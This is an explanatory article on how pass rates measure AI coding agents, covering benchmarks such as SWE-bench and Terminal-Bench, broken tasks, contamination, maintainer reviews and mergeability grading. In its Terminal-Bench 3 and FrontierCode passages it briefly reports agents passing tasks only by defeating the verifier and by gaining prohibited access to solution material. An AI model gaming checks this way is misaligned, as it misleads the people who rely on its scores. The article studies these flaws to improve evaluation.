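# Pass rates and other units for measuring AI agents on real software tasks

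## What a pass rate counts

A pass rate is the share of tasks in a fixed collection, called a benchmark, that an AI system completes correctly. It is the usual score for AI agents that write code and operate software. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task. The model outputs a command, such as opening a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which becomes input for the model's next command. The tools may be a command line, a text editor, a web browser or another application's programming interface. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

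The harness is the software that runs this loop around the model. It supplies the tools and prompts, manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and enforces the limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which starts each task, records the run and grades the result. An agent's score measures how the model and the agent harness perform together.

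### The parts of a task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), for example, is a benchmark of real programming problems taken from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an issue. A developer replies with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

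Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since a developer who edits the tests has probably written a test for the fix. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of the developer's change, and discarded candidates that produced installation or runtime errors or had no test that went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 39 pull requests collected.

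Each task has an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a verifier. The instruction is the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. The environment is the project's code before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the developer's original change, which proves that the task has a solution. The verifier is the set of tests used to determine whether an attempt passes.

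The agent must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add. The evaluation harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the agent does not see. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check that the agent has not broken anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups. An average task has about 121 tests, nine of them fail-to-pass.

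OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls the function on that input and checks that it returns the right expression. The post also introduced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that passed a screening by professional developers for unclear issues and unfair tests.

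Other benchmarks have the same basic parts. In Terminal-Bench, agents work at a command line on jobs such as compiling code or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 consists of an instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a solution known to work. Changing any of these parts can change the score. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) cites an audit in which repairing only the Terminal-Bench environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

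### The formula and its assumptions

Let $X_{ij}$ equal 1 if agent $i$ passes task $j$ and 0 if it fails. For a benchmark of $m$ tasks, the pass rate of agent $i$ is then the plain average that Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, writes as

$$y_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} X_{ij}.$$

If the agent attempts each task several times, $X_{ij}$ becomes the fraction of attempts that pass. With one attempt per task, the pass rate is usually called pass@1, to distinguish it from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ pass. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, describes pass@1 as the probability that an agent passes a task when run once on a task chosen at random from the benchmark, with each task equally likely to be chosen.

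What a pass rate measures is clear, but most leaderboard readers want to know how capable the agent is or how much work it could take over. They need some assumptions to infer either from a pass rate.

The factor $1/m$ makes every task an equal unit. In SWE-bench, the average reference solution changes 33 lines of code and the largest changes 5,888, but each solved task adds 1/2,294 to the score. Ordinary units fit a definition from Euclid, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* cites, that one magnitude measures another when the second is a whole multiple of the first. A five-line fix doesn't measure a 5,888-line fix in this sense, because nobody can say how many of the smaller fixes make up the larger one.

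The formula also records each attempt only as a pass or a fail. Jimenez and colleagues describe a model that had to fix how Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formats one section when a certain setting is on. The model edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test with the setting off failed, so the attempt scored zero, the same as an empty patch would have.

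A pass/fail score discards partial progress, which graders can measure by checking a list of requirements. In APEX-Agents, the leading system, built on Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion in 24.0% of its runs but met 39.5% of the criteria in a task on average. Vidgen and colleagues defend requiring every criterion for a pass because all their criteria are must-haves, so missing one leaves the task incomplete. The same reasoning suits software that either runs or does not, and *AgentTime* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE among the newer coding benchmarks that still score each task 0 or 1. Averaging grades on a scale from 0 to 10, however, assumes that the steps between grades are equal, which *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out may be unwarranted.

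Finally, anyone who applies the score beyond the benchmark assumes that its tasks represent a wider body of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that all 500 of the benchmark's tasks are in Python, nearly half come from the web framework Django, and five projects supply over 80%. Bug fixes make up 87%. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can make small, well-described repairs to well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work in a company's private code. Adding tasks from the same source would not help, because they would share the same bias.

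### What the pass rate does well

The pass rate has lasted for good reasons. Anthropic's guide describes code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. A test suite needs no expert reviewers and gives the same result on the same patch no matter who runs it. Running the agent is the expensive part. Ndzomga puts the median model fees for one run over 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks at $163.

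Pass rates are also usually adequate for ranking agents on the same tasks. Ndzomga used eight benchmarks and a range of harnesses to test how well results on part of a benchmark predict results on the whole. The predicted rankings stayed close to the true ones throughout, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order. Predictions of the scores worsened more, from explaining 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest test to 54% in the hardest.

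Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reach a similar conclusion for fixed pairs of model and harness, but a weaker one for models alone. For 22 benchmarks, they estimated the share of the variation affecting a ranking that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. That share was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models across harnesses. A team choosing a finished product can therefore rely on the order far more than a reader who wants to know which model is best. The SWE-bench website keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing models. Small gaps deserve caution in either case. In APEX-Agents, the top score of 24.0% was not significantly different statistically from the next score of 23.0%, even with eight runs of every task.

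### Exam marks and thermometers

Most people read more than an ordering into a percentage. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful, and three of his types matter for pass rates.

On an ordinal scale, such as marks in a school exam, only the order of the values has meaning. A pupil with 80 marks did better than one with 60, who did better than one with 40, but the two gaps need not represent equal amounts of knowledge. An exam with more hard questions could widen one gap and narrow the other. The pupil with 80 also doesn't know twice as much as the pupil with 40, because a mark of zero does not mean knowing nothing. Stevens's table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals.

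An interval scale has equal steps, so on a Celsius thermometer the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. Its zero is only a convention, so ratios of its values mean nothing. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* compares a 90°F day with the 45°F day before it. The ratio of the two temperatures is two to one in Fahrenheit but more than four to one in Celsius, where they are 32.2 and 7.2 degrees. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the warmer day is about 9% hotter than the cooler one. Lengths, durations and counts are also measured on ratio scales.

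Stevens concluded from this, according to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), that we should use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers. Ratios of lengths meet this rule because they are the same in inches and in centimetres. Averages and differences on an ordinal scale do not, because any relabelling that preserves the order is legitimate and can change them.

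Statisticians have never fully accepted the scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its users ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. The problem is minor for pass rates if one is clear about what the number is supposed to measure. A count of tasks passed is on a ratio scale, so 400 passes out of 500 are exactly twice 200. A pass rate used to measure ability is more like an exam mark. According to Anthropic's guide, scores on SWE-bench Verified went from 40% to over 80% in one year. Agents at the end of that year passed twice as many of these tasks, but they were not necessarily twice as capable.

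### Ten tasks, two agents

An invented benchmark of ten tasks shows how a pass rate can mislead even when every test is sound. Each task has a working time (the hours a skilled person would need) and a price (what a client would pay for the result).

| Tasks | Human time each | Price each | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 short | 15 minutes | $50 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 medium | 2 hours | $1,500 | 1 | 0 |
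| 1 long | 20 hours | $1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Total: 10 | 27.5 hours in all | $5,800 in all | 7 | 7 |

Both agents score 70%. To count something other than tasks, give each task a weight $w_j$ and compute

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j X_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The pass rate is the special case in which every weight is 1. When tasks are weighted by human hours, agent A completes 1.5 hours of short tasks and one medium task of 2 hours, which is 3.5 of 27.5 hours, or 13%. Agent B completes the same short tasks and the long task of 20 hours, which is 21.5 hours, or 78%. When tasks are weighted by price, A scores higher than B. A earns $300 for the short tasks and $1,500 for the medium one, which is $1,800 of $5,800, or 31%. B earns $300 for the short tasks and $1,000 for the long one, which is $1,300, or 22%.

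The agents did not change between these calculations. Which result matters depends on the purpose. A manager who wants to free up staff time has reason to prefer B, and a contractor paid by the job has reason to prefer A. But neither weighted figure is a forecast of savings or income. In their survey of the field, *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress that task-weighted scores measure performance, not economic return.

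Weighting can also make a score depend heavily on a few tasks. The long task accounts for 73% of the hours, so if B had failed it, B's score by hours would have dropped from 78% to 5%. Survey statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, $(\sum_j w_j)^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$, which is the number of equally weighted items that would carry as much information. It is 10 for the pass rate, about 4.3 for the weighting by price and 1.8 for the weighting by hours. The unweighted average treats all tasks alike, but it gets the most statistical information from a small number of them. The weights can also be wrong, and this can change which agent leads. If the long task were worth more than $1,500, B would lead by price too.

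Real leaderboards show a similar sensitivity. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which agents try to make existing code run faster. Eight submissions appear on both, and the official rankings disagree about the order of nine of the 28 possible pairs. When the researchers kept each benchmark's recorded results and swapped only the scoring rules, some pairs changed order. The scoring rules explained part of the disagreement, but the choice of tasks and the agents' results on them also contributed.

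The plain average does not account for three differences between tasks: difficulty, value and workflow complexity. Human time in the table is a rough stand-in for difficulty, though a long job can be merely tedious and a short one can be too hard for most people who try it. Value is what the finished work is worth to whoever needs it, and in the example it does not rise in step with the hours. Workflow complexity is how many dependent steps, tools, sources of information and people a job involves, which the table does not show. The 20-hour task might be done entirely in a single program, or it might require a chain of steps through two databases and a ticketing system, with a colleague's approval needed halfway through.

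## What a pass and a fail show

A pass rate is only as accurate as the individual results in it. A verifier checks what its tests cover, so it can pass bad work and fail good work. Comparing its results with a competent reviewer's judgement gives four cases.

| | The reviewer would accept the work | The reviewer would reject the work |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier passes it | Valid pass | False pass |
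| The verifier fails it | False fail | Valid fail |

Whether a patch is acceptable depends on the reviewer's standard. A functional standard requires the code to do what the task asked, while a maintainer's standard also requires it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. A clumsy patch that works is therefore a valid pass under the functional standard but a false pass under the maintainer's.

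False fails usually come from a broken task, one whose prompt, environment or verifier makes the result uninformative about the agent. For example, when OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it reported that the environments in the original SWE-bench were sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed no matter what the agent submitted.

Let $q$ be the share of attempts that deserve to pass, $\alpha$ the share of bad attempts that the verifier passes, and $\beta$ the share of good attempts that it fails. The expected pass rate is then

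$$y = q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\,\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{y-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

The company Datacurve has estimated both error rates for SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer and more realistic tasks. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests had failed 24% of the correct patches and passed 8.5% of the wrong ones. With those rates, an agent that solved 10% of tasks would score about 15%, and one that solved 90% would score about 69%. Differences between agents' scores would shrink by about a third.

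Datacurve has an interest in the result, since it promotes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. The figures are also hard to reconcile with reported scores. If tests failed 24% of correct patches for every agent, no agent could score above 76%, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that models have reached 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks. The 30 tasks may have been unusual, or the judge may have been too generous. The best models may instead avoid many false fails because they know or guess what the hidden tests look for. OpenAI's audits of individual tasks support this last explanation.

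### Fails caused by the task

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

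The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details missing from the prompt. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user asks for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The developer's fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function makes the tests crash before they check anything.

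In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered features the prompt didn't mention. One task comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs. The task describes only the last one, but its tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. An agent that passed every sound task and no flawed one would then score 83.6%, so the leading score of 80.9% was already close to the maximum possible from sound tasks alone.

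Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been out of reach. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had probably added such a parameter around version 4.1. Its training data had evidently included Django's later history, a problem known as contamination.

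To see how far contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the reference solution or specific wording from the prompt for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier. A patch written from memory may work, so the pass is valid by the functional standard, but it is poor evidence that the model could solve a problem it had never seen. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because it found contamination there to be rarer and milder.

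OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI ran a similar audit. An automated filter read each task's prompt, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied failed attempts, repeating the work several times before a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed a view from the prompt, tests and reference solution before they looked at the pipeline's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

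The reviewers sorted the flaws into four kinds. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt does not specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. These three tend to produce false fails. Low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, let incomplete work through. The engineers named low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline, the largest disagreement between the two.

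Broken tasks can therefore push a score in either direction. If a share $b$ of tasks is broken, and an agent scores $y$ overall, its pass rate $p$ on the sound tasks must lie in the range

$$\frac{y-b}{1-b} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{y}{1-b},$$

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. The lower end assumes that the agent passed every broken task, and the upper end that it passed none. With the engineers' count, a score of 80.3% means anything from 70% to 100% on the sound tasks, while 23.3% means at most 35%. The audit thus makes the exact scores hard to interpret, but it cannot explain away the improvement. Even in the least favourable case, the pass rate on sound tasks about doubled in eight months.

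The same arithmetic helps explain how a score could exceed the 76% ceiling. A score of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low coverage was the main complaint for about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main flaw should have made passing harder. It presumably guessed or remembered what those tests required.

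These calculations assume that the engineers' labels are correct and that the 445 tasks the filter did not flag are sound. Neither review examined those tasks. The labels also involve judgement. The engineers agreed with the pipeline on the type of flaw in 74% of cases.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) responds to this history by proposing "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Publishing the second score would replace the wide range above with a single number.

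### Tasks that no agent passes

False fails are hardest to spot on tasks that every agent fails, because an impossible task and a very difficult one both have a pass rate of zero. Benchmark builders still want tasks that no current agent passes, because a benchmark that current agents can mostly solve leaves little room to measure improvement in later ones.

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tried to separate the two using records from the building of Terminal-Bench 3. The records cover 1,081 pull requests and 639 tasks that agents attempted, with 28,801 runs at a logged cost of $105,933. For 125 tasks there was no honest pass, meaning no agent passed while working normally.

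Besides the ordinary runs, the records contain three kinds of control. The first runs the reference solution to check whether the verifier accepts the author's own answer. The second submits an empty solution to check whether the verifier rejects an attempt that does nothing. The third prompts the agent to pass by any available route, which reveals ways around the verifier. The researchers used this evidence to put each of the 125 tasks through a series of checks, stopping at the first one that applied.

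| Order | Check | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure faults account for at least half of the ordinary failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| 3 | Saved files prove that an agent can pass by defeating the verifier | Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
| 4 | The reference solution has run at least once and passed every time | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
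| 5 | None of the above | Solvability uncertified | 21 |

Each task gets only one label, so the order of the checks determines where a task with several faults is counted. The order does not affect the 78 candidates, because they had to clear all three earlier checks. They make up 62% of the tasks with no honest pass.

Two tasks with a pass rate of 0% show why the check is worth making. Agents tried `iron-codex` 33 times. The reference solution works, infrastructure faults did not cause most of the failures, and the median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The task appears to be hard, and agents did a lot of work on it. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

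The certification is deliberately limited. For 53 of the 78 candidates, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had only one recorded run of the reference solution, and requiring at least two would cut the list to 25. A working reference solution also proves only that the verifier accepts one answer. The Pylint task that depends on the name `get_annotation` would pass this part of the screen because the developer's patch uses the right name. Overly strict tests were the most common flaw OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, so some of the 78 may still be unfair. In others, agents may fail before they reach the intended problem, for example while installing dependencies.

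The researchers' own checks mostly supported the labels. Moving the infrastructure threshold to nearby values affected only one to three tasks, and an attempt to overturn 12 selected labels overturned none. A panel of automated judges was less reliable on contested runs, where its majority matched human labels in 41 of 53 cases.

No one could have done this sorting from pass rates. The researchers had a language model read the discussions of 555 pull requests that the benchmark's reviewers had closed without merging, and assign each a main reason for closing. Tasks turned down as too easy had an average pass rate of 64%. The average was 17% for tasks with ambiguous prompts, 18% for those with broken or unpredictable set-ups, and 10% for those that were too hard or had overly particular verifiers. A low pass rate helps to rule out easy tasks, but it does not separate a hard task from an unclear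 one. Some defects barely lower the pass rate. Tasks with verifiers that agents could trick, for example, averaged 41%.

When agents do pass a task, the amount of work it took gives some further information. For each such task, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues took the honest pass that used the fewest output tokens. After excluding tasks with suspect verifiers, they compared 217 tasks that agents rarely passed with 129 that agents passed more often. The median length of these shortest passes was 24,829 tokens for the rarely passed tasks and 12,388 for the others.

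They summarise the separation with the AUC, or area under the curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen harder task has a more expensive cheapest success than a randomly chosen easier one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{harder}} > C_{\text{easier}}) = 0.750.$$

A value of 0.5 would mean that token counts were useless for telling the groups apart, and a value of 1 would mean that they separated the groups perfectly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.700 to 0.801.

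Token counts give a graded measure, while a pass is only a yes or a no, but they are a rough guide to difficulty because they also depend on how wordy a model is, which tools it uses and how the harness handles retries. Part of the difference between rarely and often passed tasks may also come from the method, which takes the lowest token count among a task's successes. A rarely passed task has fewer successes, and the lowest of a few numbers tends to be higher than the lowest of many. The measure is also unavailable for the 125 tasks with no successes, where it would be most useful.

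### Passes that maintainers would reject

Agents sometimes pass by cheating. In the Terminal-Bench 3 records, agents could pass 4 of the 125 tasks without an honest pass (about 3%) only by defeating the verifier. Far more often, an agent makes a real attempt that passes the tests but that the project would not accept.

The research organisation METR (2026) measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. For each one, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

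METR's main analysis counts a patch as acceptable only if it passed the tests and the maintainer then accepted it. To check whether this excluded good patches, maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly failed patch for only one issue. OpenAI found at least 82 flawed tasks in the same benchmark, but the two results may be compatible. METR did not choose the patches at random, and with so few issues, the true share with a wrongly failed patch could plausibly be as high as 19%. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers did, so they may reject, for its style, a patch that the tests failed unfairly.

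#### The human baseline

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges. To measure this, METR had them review 47 of the benchmark's reference solutions without telling them that the projects had already merged these patches. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a score of 100% means the model's patches are accepted as often as the original human ones. A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test results need no adjustment because every reference solution passes the tests.

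Before this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers accepted was on average 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The underlying averages follow from those two gaps. If $A$ is the average test pass rate and $M$ the average acceptance rate, then

$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives $M \approx 22.7\%$ and $A \approx 57.6\%$. Dividing 22.7 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 33.4%. Put another way, maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's own summary is that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not be merged, even allowing for the noise.

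The division assumes that inconsistency only causes maintainers to turn down good patches. If they also accepted 5% of bad ones by mistake, the formula for correcting a noisy verifier would apply, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.32$. The true acceptance rate would then be about 28%, and the gap nearly 30 points. But some maintainers may have recognised patches that their projects had merged, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

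The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. A standard 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. The published standard error therefore understates the uncertainty in the gap's size, but none of these changes removes the gap.

METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it. The models' adjusted scores were again roughly half their test scores, so the result does not depend on maintainers being fussy about final details.

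#### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected the patches for quite different reasons. Some patches passed the tests but did not fix the issue, and others fixed it but broke something else. Both kinds are false passes even by the functional standard, and better tests could catch them. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests were never meant to detect.

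The mix of faults changed from model to model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests despite functional faults. Claude 4 Opus had only a slightly higher acceptance rate than its predecessor, but the main fault in many of its attempts shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality. Such patches would take a maintainer less work to repair, which an accept-or-reject count does not record. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

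The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so some of the variation may reflect how strict each reviewer was.

#### What the gap means for agents

METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one patch and had no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study covers one harness and one benchmark. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the results do not describe the agents of late 2026.

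The review was artificial in other ways, which affected acceptance in both directions. The maintainers could not run the automated checks they normally rely on, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. They were also asked to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept.

For forecasters, it matters more whether acceptance by maintainers is improving more slowly than test scores. METR estimates that the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 fewer percentage points a year than test scores did, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Restricting the sample to models that led the field at release reduces the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Five models are too few to settle the question, and METR calls the evidence weak.

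The level gap looks much larger when converted into human working time. METR used the benchmark's estimates of how long a developer would need for each task to calculate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Most tasks in the benchmark are short and similar in length, so these two figures involve extrapolation and are less stable than the gap in acceptance rates.

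### Benchmarks that grade mergeability

Having maintainers review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark FrontierCode to try to capture maintainers' standards in a reusable verifier. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. More than 20 open-source developers built its 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

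The developers write a list of criteria for each task and mark some as blockers, faults that would stop them merging the patch. An attempt passes if it meets all the blockers. It also receives a score, which is a weighted share of all the criteria it meets, or zero if it misses any blocker. For one attempt,

$$s = B \cdot \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $r_k$ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, and $B$ is 1 only if the attempt meets every blocker. Two working patches can thus get different scores, unlike in SWE-bench, but a patch that nobody would merge gets nothing.

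Several of the checks address flaws that the audits found elsewhere. Before the tests run, a language model can adapt them to the names the agent chose, so that a good patch doesn't fail because of a function's name. The grader checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how much it may change. A language model grades qualities such as readability. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and to fail with a good one that differs from the reference solution.

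One task shows what the stricter standard adds. The agent has to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for only the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The program's output is identical either way, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, these warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch failed.

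Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, uses tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1. Every model in the published comparison scored lower, and the differences between models widened.

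| Model, at its best reasoning setting | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These figures are average scores, not pass rates. An attempt that meets every blocker can still lose marks on lesser criteria, so the pass rate must be at least as high as the average score. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore met all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts. Comparing these figures with METR's can't show whether the gap has closed, because FrontierCode uses different tasks, which its builders chose to be hard.

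The benchmark's accuracy is difficult to judge from outside. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same post they apply the figure to misclassification errors in general. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents the public audits that exposed flaws in older benchmarks. Outside Cognition, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes its own implementation of the benchmark, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. An attempt that would otherwise have passed scores zero if the agent gained prohibited access to solution material.

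Benchmark designers disagree more deeply about what a prompt may leave unsaid. Cognition deliberately keeps prompts short and grades agents on requirements that they should infer from the code. For example, if a prompt reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task whose prompt describes the required behaviour in detail, including how many times faster the new program must run. Full instructions reduce the risk of false fails, but they remove much of the judgement that real work requires.

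OpenAI counted unstated requirements as a flaw only where an agent could not reasonably infer them, so the two positions are compatible in principle, but someone still has to decide which inferences are reasonable. Something a capable newcomer could not know may seem obvious to a maintainer who has worked on the project for years. That risk also applies to merged human work. Cognition's reviewers ended up with a reference solution that differed from the project's own pull request in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0.

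Evidence from office work suggests that the newest models can still pass benchmarks without meeting an employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

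## Difficulty hidden in the average

Even a benchmark with no broken tasks contains both easy and hard work, and its pass rate averages over them. A higher score may come from progress on easy tasks, hard tasks or both, and telling which requires a measure of difficulty. Researchers use three such measures, which can give different results for the same task.

### Difficulty for people, for agents and in the code

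Difficulty for humans usually means the time a skilled developer would need. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified estimated this time for every task. Difficulty for agents means how often agents fail. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, define it for task $j$ as

$$D_j = \frac{\text{agents that failed task } j}{\text{agents that attempted task } j}.$$

Structural difficulty covers how many lines and files the reference solution changes, how many separate places it edits, and how large and deeply nested the project's folders are.

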